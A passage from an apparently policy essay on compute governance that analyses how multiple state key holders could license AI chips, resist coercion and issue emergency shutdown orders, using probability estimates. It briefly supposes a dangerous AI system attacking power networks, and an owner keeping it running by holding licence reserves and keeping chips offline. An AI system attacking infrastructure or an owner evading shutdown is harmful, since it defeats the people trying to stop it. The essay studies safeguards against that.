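A waiting period would give a holder time to reconsider. The holder's secure module could be set not to complete a signature on a rule change until 90 days after the holder first approved it, and the holder could cancel at any time before then. A coercer would therefore have to keep up the threat for three months.

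The internet's root key changes even more slowly. According to a presentation hosted by DNS-OARC, a forum for people who operate the domain name system, the replacement key appeared on 11 January 2025, software could begin to trust it 30 days later, and ICANN scheduled it to start signing on 11 October 2026.

A waiting period helps only if governments use it to get the threat lifted, which European governments failed to do in the months before SWIFT's 2018 deadline. It also leaves chips vulnerable for longer if the rule change includes an urgent security fix.

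### A promise to respond together

The holders could promise that if anyone threatened one of them over a signature, the others would refuse to sign any rule change the coercer wanted and would keep licensing the threatened state's chips. They could act sooner than the EU could use its Anti-Coercion Instrument.

The promise would make the coercer less likely to carry out its threat. In the earlier example, the ally facing a $1 billion loss of trade should have accepted any demand costing it less than $400 million. If the promise cut the chance of being punished for refusing from 50% to 20%, and the chance of being punished after signing stayed at 10%, the ally should accept only demands costing it less than $100 million.

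A pledge by key holders to support one another works only if the coercer believes they will keep it, and Europe's unity over the gas pipeline in 1982 did not recur over Iran in 2018. A pledge could also draw holders into disputes that do not concern them, and an ally that knew it had their support might be less willing to compromise.

### One design against two demands

A combined design might use these rules:

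- Five states hold keys: the dominant power, its main rival and three mid-sized states.
- Any two of them can license a chip for a month, and owners may keep two months of licences in reserve.
- Any two can extend the current rules for three months.
- All five must sign a rule change, with a 90-day waiting period.
- A chip without a valid licence falls back on the baseline.
- The mid-sized states divide their shares between two domestic bodies, publish all requests, and promise to respond together.

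Suppose the dominant power tells the three mid-sized states to stop licensing the rival's data centres. The rival can sign for itself and needs only one other signature, so the dominant power must get all three states to yield. If each state has an independent 0.2 chance of yielding, the dominant power's chance of success is 0.008. If a licence required three signatures, the dominant power would need only two of the states to yield, and its chance of success would be about 0.10.

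The design is much weaker in a serious dispute. If each of the three states has a 0.8 chance of yielding, the dominant power succeeds 51% of the time. In that case, the rival's data centres could use their reserves until about the end of April and then do only baseline work. If one mid-sized state resisted, the rival could keep its existing chips running, but the dominant power could still withhold new ones.

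The rule on extensions prevents another way of forcing a shutdown. If an extension needed three signatures, the dominant power could get two mid-sized states to let the current rules expire, without interfering with the licences themselves. Its own chips would normally stop too, but it might accept that if it had secretly found a way around the rules.

If the dominant power demanded a rule letting its own data centres run without licences, the rival would also have to sign it. The rival would presumably refuse, so the rule would fail even if all three mid-sized states gave in.

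The dominant power could try to negotiate the rival's agreement. If the two struck a deal, as Washington and Beijing did over Nexperia, only the mid-sized states could block the rule, and in a serious dispute there is a 51% chance that they would all give in. The 90-day waiting period would help somewhat. If each signing state had a 30% chance of cancelling during that period, the chance that the rule took effect would fall to about 18%.

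The dominant power could also attach its rule to an urgent security fix and refuse to sign the fix separately. The other holders could extend the current rules, but their chips would remain vulnerable. They might eventually accept the rule to get the fix, even without any other threat.

Both results also assume that the dominant power cannot order the chipmaker to release firmware that ignores the holders' keys.

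### The cost in an emergency

The delays that protect an ally from pressure would also protect an owner who kept a dangerous AI system running. Suppose a system in one data centre starts attacking power networks, and all five holders want to stop it. An owner with two months of licences in reserve could keep it running until they expired, and a new rule would take 90 days.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* prioritizes speed. It proposes a "pause button" for dangerous AI training and recommends that regulators be able to revise limits quickly. It cites the EU's AI Act as a model because the Act lets the Commission update computing thresholds without full parliamentary approval.

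The holders could add an emergency order that takes effect at once if four of them sign it and expires after seven days unless four sign again. To use the order against its rival, the dominant power would still have to win over the same three states. It would no longer have to wait for the rival's reserves to run out, but it would have to make all three states sign again every week.

A high threshold could also make the order fail when it is needed. If each of the five governments has a 90% chance of responding within an hour, there is an 8% chance that fewer than four will respond. With a threshold of three, the chance of failure falls to about 1%, but the dominant power would then need only two of the mid-sized states to go along with it.

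The order also has to reach the chips, and a hostile owner could prevent that by keeping them offline. The only dependable way to stop such an owner is to let its licences expire, which requires keeping its licences short and its reserve small.

A designer could therefore give weekly licences with no reserve to large clusters that train new AI models, and longer licences to chips running approved systems. An ally could probably tolerate an interrupted training run better than the loss of computing in its hospitals. But this arrangement would not help if a system the holders had approved turned out to be dangerous.

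### The case for fewer holders

Every additional approver can delay a good rule as well as a bad one. Suppose each government has a 90% chance of approving a sensible rule within a month. If all must sign, the rule will pass within the month 73% of the time with three governments, 59% with five, and 39% with nine. Each new holder also adds a site to guard and more officials someone could bribe or threaten.

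A few firm holders can also resist pressure better than many weak ones. If the dominant power is one of three holders and the threshold is two, it can force approval or refusal about 10% of the time when each of the other two yields 5% of the time. With nine holders and a threshold of five, it can do so about 19% of the time when each of the other eight yields 30% of the time.

These figures are a reason to choose holders that can withstand pressure, but the states best able to withstand it are often powerful enough to threaten others. A small state left out of the group would have no signature to give or withhold. It could share an approver's seat with other small states, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, but they would need their own voting rule, and a dominant power could pressure the members whose votes decided whether the bloc signed.
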